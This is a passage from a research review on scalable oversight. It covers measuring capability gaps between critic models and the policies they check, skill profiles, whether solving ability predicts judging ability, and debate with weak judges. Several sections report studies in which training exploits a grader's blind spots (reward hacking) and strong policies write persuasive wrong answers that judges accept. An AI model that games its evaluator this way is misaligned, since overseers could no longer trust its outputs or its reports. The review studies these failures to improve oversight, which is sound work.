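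One policy, Qwen3.5-9B, completed no tasks on the hardest benchmark, DeepSWE, with any critic. The critic improved the result in 32 of the other 33 combinations of policy, critic and benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol was usually the most helpful critic, but how much it helped depended on the policy and the benchmark. On the two easier benchmarks, it added 12.4 and 15.0 points to Qwen3.5-9B's success rate, while self-criticism added at most 2.7. On DeepSWE, two stronger policies each gained 6.2 points from self-criticism, at least as much as from Claude. Self-criticism used more computation than the policy working alone, so some of that gain may not be due to the criticism.

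The software around the critic also changed its apparent strength. Before delivering a note, the system had the critic model check whether the evidence supported the note, and the system ran a similar check before treating a problem as solved. With GPT-5.6-Sol as critic and Qwen3.8-27B as policy, removing both checks cut the gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 7.9 points to 2.6. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

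A defender of this definition can answer that researchers should give every critic's feedback to the same policy, in the same set-up. Differences in results then reflect the critics, apart from chance. Kim and colleagues go further and score the whole exchange. A model judge reads the draft, the critique and the revision, and rates whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score helped its policy more than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training did. But the smaller critic had learned what helps one particular policy, and a comparison using only that policy doesn't show which critic would help a different one more.

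Counting the real and invented flaws a critic reports gives a measure that doesn't depend on how well a reader uses the criticism. This may be the better choice when a human judge needs to know what is wrong. A team that wants a policy to fix its own mistakes has more reason to care about the combined result of critic and policy, even if it can't tell how much the critic contributed.

### The policy's side of the gap

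Calculating a capability gap requires the same measure for both models, and skill at finding errors has no obvious counterpart for a policy. Researchers could test the policy as a critic too. In the earlier invented pair, the critic found more planted bugs than the policy did. That makes the critic the better reviewer, but it doesn't show whether the critic can find the policy's own mistakes, because a policy that reviews poorly could still make errors that are very hard to spot.

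A closer counterpart is how often a fixed set of critics misses the policy's errors. Saunders and colleagues measured something like this when they tested critics on summaries from models of different strengths. Engels and colleagues followed the same logic when they gave overseer and overseen separate Elo ratings. With enough critics and policies, researchers could estimate a skill for each critic and a difficulty for each policy's errors, much as item response theory does for test-takers and questions. The two numbers would describe different abilities on a shared scale. This works only if critics rank in roughly the same order from one policy to the next. Mei and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do, since no single critic was best in every setting.

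Someone choosing a critic for a particular policy may not need a gap, because the catch rate on that policy's errors is what matters. But when the policy improves, its old errors no longer represent the new ones, and finding a fresh sample of real errors requires the expert checking that the critic was supposed to reduce. Planted errors help because whoever planted a bug knows where it is, even if nobody could find all the others. But people can only plant errors in work they understand. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant them instead, which might also produce bugs closer to the ones that models make naturally. The critic's score would then depend on how well the planting model hides errors, a skill that could also be measured in the policy.

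## Strength as a profile of separate abilities

A critic's catch rate, a general ability score and an accuracy figure are all averages over kinds of error. The alternative is to describe each model by its ability profile, with a separate score for each skill.

The best argument for treating strength as a profile is that an average can lead to the wrong prediction about a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25. The profile also shows which ability was too low, which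 helps a team that wants to fix the failure.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every relevant skill and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the profiles don't put them in order. Anyone who wants a single gap then has to choose weights. With $c_k$ and $p_k$ for the critic's and policy's scores on skill $k$, and weights $w_k$ that add up to 1,

$$\text{gap} = \sum_k w_k\,(p_k - c_k).$$

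If the policy dominates, no choice of weights can put the critic ahead. If neither dominates, some weights favour the critic and others favour the policy. This invented pair shows how:

| | Algebra | Code | Law | Equal weights | 70% algebra, 20% code, 10% law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Policy | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 65 |

The critic is 10 points behind the policy with equal weights and 5 points ahead on the algebra-heavy mix. Other weights give anything from a 20-point lead for the critic (all algebra) to a 40-point lead for the policy (all code).

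When an experiment has a known mix of tasks, the weights aren't arbitrary, and the weighted average is the accuracy on that mix. But the gap between the two models may have a different size, or even a different sign, for someone who uses them on other work.

Dominance also depends on how finely researchers divide the skills, because splitting a skill into parts can break dominance but can't create it. If each skill were an independent coin toss between two models, one of them would lead on all 3 skills a quarter of the time, but on all 18 only about once in 131,000. Real skills are correlated, so dominance is more common than that.

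Even so, often none of the best current models is better than another at everything. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark covering eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) drops a model from consideration only if another is strictly better on every objective. Three models remained when the objectives were code, mathematics and instruction-following.

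Models can also be hard to order within one field. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, not a significant difference. Gaps within a field can vary with the benchmark. Both models were more than 20 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but within a point of it on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured how efficiently models' correct programs ran. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of 13 models that no other model significantly beat on speed, memory or energy use, but Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest Python and PHP code on one of the two problem sets.

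### The weakest skill under training

An average score describes a critic well as long as the policy keeps making the same kinds of error in the same proportions. Training can change those proportions because it rewards the flawed answers that the critic accepts.

Suppose a critic catches 90% of one kind of flaw and 30% of another, and the policy's flawed answers are at first split evenly between the two. The critic catches 60% of them overall. Now suppose each round of training scales each kind's share of the flawed answers in proportion to the rate at which the critic accepts that kind. After one round, 87.5% of the flawed answers contain the flaw that the critic usually misses, and it catches only 37.5% of flawed answers overall. After two rounds it catches 31%, close to its 30% rate on that flaw alone, although the critic itself hasn't changed.

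This example leaves out correct answers, which a decent critic accepts more often than either kind of flawed one. If the policy can find the right answer, training will mostly push it toward that answer, so the critic's weakest skill matters most on problems the policy can't reliably solve. The policy also can't choose its questions, so a critic's weakness in law doesn't matter when the question is about algebra. The skills that matter here are therefore those needed to spot different flaws in the same kind of answer, such as mathematical and programming errors in an engineering calculation.

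*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument from economics. It builds on a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that people with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. The paper argues that training an AI must have the same effect whenever the evaluation covers fewer qualities than the designer cares about. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, goes further and argues that one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make a score unusable once a search is looking for inputs where the score is wrong.

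Experiments support part of this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training. But when the checker wrongly accepted every answer with a certain feature, training could stall or collapse, even if such answers were rare at first. The overall error rate didn't predict the outcome, and in one comparison the checker with the lower error rate harmed training more.

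*Checking the Checkers* also concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but adds that a weakness matters only if the policy's answers exploit it often enough for training to reinforce them. A critic's weakest skill may therefore do little harm if the policy rarely makes the errors that skill is needed to catch.

It is less clear that training concentrates on one weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the grader had made. The weak grader made more mistakes as training went on, but the proportion of each kind hardly changed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also describes errors spreading. The score from a more trusted judge rose and then fell, while the training score kept improving and the set of wrongly credited criteria kept growing.

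Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues fits the argument better. Even when the model was trained with the more accurate grader, strong judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without the checklist preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the checklist rewarded, but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

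Experiments provide good evidence that training can exploit a grader's blind spots, and that the grader's average error rate is a poor guide to the resulting damage. The stronger claim, that a critic's lowest score predicts where the policy's errors will go, still lacks direct experimental support, because none of these experiments measured a critic's profile before training and then checked whether the policy's errors moved towards the critic's weakest skill.

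### How uneven models are

The most detailed profiles come from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. They wrote scoring guides for 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, different kinds of knowledge, and features of the question such as how unusual it is. GPT-4o used the guides to rate how much each of 16,108 benchmark questions demanded on each scale, from 0 to 5 or above. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales.

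The models are now old (the best was OpenAI's o1), but they had different strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason step by step, including some small ones, did better at logic and mathematics, at identifying relevant information and at questions about what other people think. A small reasoning model could therefore easily be better than a large model without such training at some abilities and worse at others.

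The researchers also used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. On new tasks and benchmarks, their predictions were better than those of systems that worked from the text of the questions. The ratings therefore contain useful information, but this comparison didn't test whether a profile predicts better than a single ability score.

Researchers now call this unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it against human performance. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts in competition mathematics, but 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning. The paper's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It falls to 0.91 for Gemini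 3 Pro, mainly because visual reasoning improved so much. The example uses only two tasks, so it illustrates the method but gives little evidence about the trend.

The index could accompany a general score, but it doesn't show which skill is weak. A model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores swapped would have the same average and the same jaggedness, but a team that needed a critic for mathematical proofs would make a serious mistake by treating the two models as equivalent.

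Models still had large gaps in their abilities in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. The six models tested tended to succeed on different questions.

By November, Ethan Mollick was writing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that jaggedness was no longer about simple errors, which made it harder to describe. Judgement, the ability that matters most for a critic, was still one of the weaker areas. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their performance on tasks with checkable answers was still improving exponentially.

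### The case for a single number

The best argument against treating strength as a profile of separate abilities is that most of the variation in models' benchmark scores lies along one dimension. Researchers measure this by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. They call this sum the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

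In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component captured 79.4% of the variation among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks to a single factor. The figure in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) is almost 70%.

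Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a lower figure, about half, and little structure in the rest. The second component was borderline significant, and the others were no larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks requiring a series of actions but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

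Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons why one component is so large. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities.

If the abilities are separate, training a critic only to find bugs could improve that skill and little else, and the critic's general score would then be a poor guide to how well it finds bugs. CriticGPT was a specialised critic of this kind. The studies above mostly cover general-purpose models, so their results may not apply to it.

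As with time horizons, a wide range of release dates inflates these percentages. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is imprecise enough that the data are also consistent with no fall. The adjusted figure is still more relevant for a critic and policy from the same period.

Extra dimensions also improved Zhu's predictions only slightly. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained about 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional and agentic work, and three factors explained about 81%. The advantage of using several factors disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

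### How large the general share must be

Whether one number is enough depends on how far apart the critic and policy are, so no fixed percentage can settle it. We can work this out with a simple version of the model in *AI Cartography* (2026), which divides each score into a general part, a specific part and noise.

Ignore the noise for now and let $g$ be the share of variation that comes from general ability. A model's standardised score on skill $k$ is then

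$$x_k = \sqrt{g}\,G + \sqrt{1-g}\,S_k,$$

where $G$ is its general ability and $S_k$ its specific ability, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the policy is $\delta$ standard deviations ahead in general ability. Its expected lead on the skill is $\sqrt{g}\,\delta$. The difference between the two models' specific parts adds a random amount with variance $2(1-g)$. If the specific parts are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the policy also leads on this skill is

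$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{g}{2(1-g)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this chance for several values.

| General share of variation | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 60% | 67% | 81% | 96% |
| 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |

A reader can be 95% sure that the general score ranks the two models correctly on the tested skill only if the general share is at least 58% for a gap of two standard deviations, 84% for a gap of one, and 96% for a gap of half. Published shares are mostly between 50% and 80%, so a general score is usually good enough when the gap is wide, as when an old model criticises a much newer one, but not when the models are a standard deviation or less apart.

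The calculation slightly understates how well the general score predicts which model is better at a skill, because it counts some measurement noise as specific ability. Averaging over skills also makes the prediction more reliable. If general ability accounts for 60% of the variation and the models' general scores are one standard deviation apart, the chance of getting the order right rises from 81% on one skill to 96% on an equal mix of four. But if training makes every skill matter separately, the policy would lead on all four only 42% of the time.

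These percentages describe benchmark scores. Researchers running an oversight experiment need to know how much of the variation in oversight success the general gap explains, which factor analysis of benchmarks can't show. To measure this, they would have to test many pairs of models and see how far the results scatter around the trend.

Using the full profile instead would also be difficult. A graph can't have 18 horizontal axes, and Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, far too few to estimate a separate effect for each of 18 skills. It is more practical to plot success against the gap in general ability and mark the pairs in which neither model dominates on the few skills the task requires. If the marked pairs fall well off the trend, the single number leaves out something important.

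## Does solving a problem well predict judging it well?

The evidence shows that models that solve problems well also tend to judge them well, but the connection is too loose for a team to choose a critic by its solving accuracy. Ranking critics by solving accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by skill at finding errors, so it matters which one researchers measure.

### A critic that solves the problem again

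The connection between solving and judging is easiest to see in a critic that works out its own answer and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. Let $a$ be the critic's solving accuracy and $c$ the chance that a critic with a wrong answer has the same wrong answer as the policy.

When the policy is right, the critic accepts only if it is right too. When the policy is wrong, the critic accepts only if it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability $(1-a)c$. So

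$$\text{true positive rate} = a, \qquad \text{true negative rate} = 1-(1-a)c.$$

With a solving accuracy of 60%, the critic accepts 60% of right answers. It rejects 92% of wrong ones if $c$ is 0.2, but only 68% if $c$ is 0.8. Two critics with the same solving accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of four in how many wrong answers they accept (8% versus 32%).

The balanced accuracy (their average) is

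$$\frac{1+a-(1-a)c}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is lowest when $c=1$, where it equals $a$, the share of problems the critic solves, and highest when $c=0$, where it equals $(1+a)/2$. A critic that solves 60% of the problems should therefore have a balanced accuracy between 60% and 80%.

This model assumes that each problem has a single correct final answer that the critic can compare with its own. Exam mathematics fits this assumption, but essays and computer programs do not, since two programs can look quite different and both work. The model also assumes that the critic ignores the policy's reasoning and is as likely to solve the problems the policy gets wrong as the ones it gets right. In practice, the problems the policy gets wrong are usually harder, so the true negative rate would tend to be lower than the formula gives.

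### Fifteen models judging one another

The largest test of the connection is *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o, all now old, as both policies and judges. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning about ordinary text. Each model tried each problem 64 times, and its solving accuracy was the share of attempts that were right. The difficulty score of problem $x$ was the average of these shares over the $M$ models,

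$$d(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x),$$

so a high score means an easy problem. Every model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. Half the answers were right wherever the samples allowed it.

Across all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was close to linear, but it varied with difficulty. On medium problems (scores between 40% and 50%), it was still linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems (10% to 30%), better solvers were hardly better judges, and in mathematics the balanced accuracy of their judgements levelled off at about 65%. On easy problems (80% to 90%), balanced accuracy rose linearly until solving accuracy reached about 90%, after which small gains in solving went with large gains in judging.

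A high correlation means the points lie close to a line, but the line can still be shallow. The table compares some of the approximate mathematics results with the range that re-solving would give.

| Difficulty score | Judge | Solves | Balanced accuracy | Range from re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 40–70% |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | 60–80% |
| 40–50% | A weaker solver | 50% | 70% | 50–75% |
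| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | 80–90% |

On the harder problems, Qwen2.5-72B judged about as well as re-solving could allow, so it probably also used other clues, such as obvious slips in the policy's working. On the medium problems, Qwen3-32B did worse than it would have by ignoring the policy's reasoning and comparing its own final answer with the policy's. It led by 30 points in solving but only about 5 points in judging.

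Zhou and colleagues think judging levels off on hard problems because even the best solvers there are unreliable. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model that solves 60% of the problems has a correct solution to compare against more often than one that solves 40%. Their explanation for easy problems is more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy at judging differed by about 10 points. Solving ability can't account for that difference, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it comes from the ability to notice subtle mistakes.

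There is good evidence that models re-solve problems when they judge answers. As problems got harder, the judges accepted fewer right answers, but their true negative rate showed no clear trend. Re-solving would produce this pattern if $c$ is small. On hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options, balanced accuracy fell below 50%, worse than a coin toss. With three options, a judge that re-solves the problem and always picks a wrong option would accept no right answers. It would reject half of the wrong ones, because half the time it would have picked the other wrong option, so its balanced accuracy would be 25%.

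Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to check GPT-4o's written verdicts for failed attempts to solve the problem. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Failed solutions are therefore a major cause of wrongful rejections, but the other 61% had a different cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

### The same judge, a better policy

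A judge's solving accuracy also isn't enough to predict how well it will judge a particular policy's answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, so the stronger policy's errors didn't come from a harder set of problems.

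Re-solving alone is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate of 17%. A judge that re-solves each problem rejects every wrong answer to the problems it can solve, so its true negative rate is at least its solving accuracy. If Qwen2.5-72B judged only by re-solving, it could solve at most 17% of these problems, but it solved about 40% even of those with difficulty scores between 20% and 30%. It probably accepted many answers that it would not have reached itself.

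The researchers' explanation is that strong policies write persuasive wrong answers. Strong policies make an early mistake, such as missing a case, but otherwise argue coherently, whereas weak policies contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or never state an answer. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for these faults and found fewer in those from stronger policies. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because answers also change in many other ways as the policy improves. A more direct test would add careless slips to a strong policy's wrong answers and check whether judges reject more of them.

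Longer reasoning helped only partly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. These judges caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which the ordinary models had not done consistently, but they still caught fewer errors when stronger models had written the solutions.

A better solver may add little as a judge when the policy it judges is strong. Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter a policy's answers. On strong policies, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, and neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 points.

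### Giving the judge the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a judge needs to know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these 40 questions, and the researchers corrected the 15 that were wrong or badly argued. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, each asked to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

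The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts, split by whether the judge answered the question correctly itself. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert's answer, judge had been right | Expert's answer, judge had been wrong |
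|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The last column shows that an expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement on the same questions, so not knowing the answer was very likely the main problem. The first two columns alone couldn't establish this, because a question that a judge can't answer may be hard to judge for other reasons too. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answers as the reference didn't help, and its agreement with the experts on those questions was only 0.16.

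This is the best evidence for measuring critics by solving accuracy, but it supports a narrower definition. The judge needs the answer to the particular question, and its average accuracy on a benchmark only shows how often it is likely to have that answer. An expert's reference answer could also make up for a weaker judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B could judge better with a reference answer than GPT-4o did without one.

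### Solving the problem and misjudging the answer

A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, had several models solve problems and also choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same problems. Better solvers were better judges on average, but the models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, all the models reached about 95% accuracy in judging.

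In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x)+1$, and the task is to find a point on $y=f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8)+1$, so $f(8)=2$ and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem correctly. When asked to judge answers to it, however, the model criticised the correct one and praised one that had halved the 4 instead of doubling it and got a sum of 4.

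Some of these failures may be inconsistency, since a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. But Sun and colleagues attributed the gap to models solving problems less well when they are asked to judge. Elasky and colleagues found a related weakness in gpt-oss-20B, which worked through far fewer problems itself when it had a critique to read.

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before each verdict, and varied what they rewarded. The table gives its accuracy at choosing the correct answer on one benchmark and the share of solved problems that it misjudged.

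| Reward | Judging accuracy | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Correct solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Correct verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding the model only for correct solutions made it a worse judge. The same reward helped when combined with a reward for correct verdicts, so the ability to solve a problem seems useful to a judge that has also learned to apply that ability.

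### Where checking is easier than solving

All this seems to conflict with the common view that checking an answer is easier than finding one, which is clearly right for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Zhou and colleagues also mention optimisation problems in which a solver can supply a dual certificate with its answer. The certificate proves a limit on how good any solution could be. If the proposed solution reaches that limit, the checker knows it is optimal without searching for alternatives.

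*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning in general, treating an argument as a chain of deductions from premises to a conclusion. A solver has to find a valid chain, while a checker only has to see whether each step in a given chain follows. If there are three possible moves at each of ten steps, the solver has 59,049 chains to choose from, while the checker has ten steps to read.

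This advantage depends on how reliably the checker assesses each step. Suppose it is right about each step 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will accept a sound ten-step argument about 82% of the time and a sound fifty-step argument about 36% of the time. It will reject an argument with one faulty step at least 98% of the time. That is an excellent true negative rate, but Zhou and colleagues saw poor ones with strong policies. Models evidently don't assess every step this well, perhaps because a strong policy's faulty steps look much like its sound ones.

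Checking is easiest when an answer comes with something the checker can test without solving the problem again, such as a pair of factors, a formal proof or a quotation from a document. A multiple-choice answer given only as a letter includes nothing like this, so the judge has to solve the question. Claims that nothing is wrong are also hard to check. A critic can show that a program is faulty by naming one input on which it fails, but the critic has to rule out every bug before approving the program.

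In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared solving and judging on the same questions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This gave 350 pairs of answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and verdicts that contradicted each other counted as wrong.

| Model | All questions: solving | All questions: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
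|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the four models ranked the same at solving problems as at judging answers. The closeness of their solving and judging percentages means less, because it depends on the scoring. A judge has to give the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders, so one that guessed at random would score only 25%.

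All four models were worse at judging code than at writing it, but better at judging mathematics than at solving it. GPT-4o, for example, judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems. One likely reason is that a judge can solve a mathematics problem itself and compare its final number with the two it is given, but can't tell whether a program works by comparing it with its own. There were only 42 coding questions, but the gaps are too large and consistent to dismiss. The coding gap was not permanent, though, since OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at its highest effort setting.

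Judging an agent may require checking what it did as well as reading what it wrote. If an agent reports that it has moved some files, the judge has to look at the file system to know whether it did. *AJ-Bench* (2026) therefore tests judges that can use tools in the environment where the agent worked. Skill at using those tools could matter as much as the ability to do the agent's task, and exam scores may not measure either one.

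### Critics matched on solving accuracy

Studies that compare existing models don't separate solving ability from judging ability very well, because models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. A more informative study would take critics with the same solving accuracy, train them differently in criticism, and test them on answers from the same policies.

*JudgeBench* offers a rough version of this comparison. Llama 3.1 8B judged 40.9% of the pairs correctly, and a version that another team had trained for judging got 53.4% right. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. But the comparison favours reward models, because they score each answer separately and so their verdicts can't change with the order of the answers. Tan and colleagues also didn't measure whether the extra training had changed how well these models solve problems.

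Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, came much closer to the experiment described above, although they aimed to improve solving. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same set of mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct solutions. They gave the other its own earlier answers, half of them right and half wrong, and rewarded it for judging them correctly. Both copies ended with similar solving accuracy. The researchers then had them judge answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

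| Size (parameters) | Solving accuracy: trained to solve | Solving accuracy: trained to judge | Judging accuracy: trained to solve | Judging accuracy: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, two judges with nearly the same solving accuracy differed by 16 points in judging accuracy. At 3 billion, the difference was 10.5 points, and training to solve problems had made the model a worse judge. Solving accuracy did not determine judging accuracy in these small models.

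The 7-billion-parameter result points the other way. The two copies differed by only 0.7 points, and training to solve had improved the model's judging by 4.4 points. If skill at solving generally carries over to judging in larger models, solving accuracy could be a reasonable measure for the critics that developers use now. But a trend across three small models is weak evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues report that *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) found that models don't naturally get better at checking their own answers as they grow or become better solvers.

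The experiment also shows that learning to judge can improve solving. The copies trained only to judge became about as good at solving as the copies trained to solve. Some of the correlation in studies such as Zhou and colleagues' may therefore arise because skill at judging helps models solve problems.

To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat this design with much larger models and with several policies of different strengths. They would also need to match the critics' solving accuracy on the problems being judged, because similar averages can hide differences. For example, on one competition, the 7-billion-parameter copy trained to solve got 18.1% of the problems right, while the copy trained to judge got 11.7%. Reporting the true positive and true negative rates separately would show whether a critic had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more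 willing to reject answers.

The critics should also have to name the flaws they find. Chen and colleagues tested only verdicts, and a critic that can't solve a problem might still write a useful comment on it, as may have happened in the competition mathematics test by Jin and colleagues. If critics matched in this way did equally well on every policy's answers, a team could choose between them by solving accuracy alone. If the ones trained in criticism still did better, especially on wrong answers from the strongest policies, the team would need to test directly how well each critic finds errors.

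## Do the kind of gap and shared mistakes matter as well as its size?

Two judges can be equally far behind a policy for different reasons. Suppose a policy answers 90% of questions about a long document correctly, and each judge answers 60%. One judge is as capable as the policy but hasn't seen the document, while the other has read it but can't follow the reasoning. If only the size of the gap matters, we can also learn about the second judge from experiments on the first. That would be useful, because hiding a document is much easier than finding a model with exactly the right weakness.

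The evidence suggests that the two judges are not interchangeable. A critic can give the first judge what it lacks by quoting the right passage, but a quotation won't improve the second judge's reasoning. Whether the critic makes the same mistakes as the policy also matters, although the benefit of choosing a different kind of model is less certain than it first appears.

### A hidden article or a harder problem

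*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied both kinds of gap, with models that are now old. The study used 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and one of four models then chose between them. On three reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and software confirmed their quotations were genuine. On five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth task used images.

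The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The last row is the most informative because the judge and the debaters were the same model. The gap in parameters, training compute and general ability was zero in both columns, yet debate helped in one and did harm in the other. Those three measures describe the model itself, so they don't change when the judge is denied the article. Solving accuracy can change, if researchers test the judge without the article, but a gap caused by missing information then looks the same as a gap in skill.

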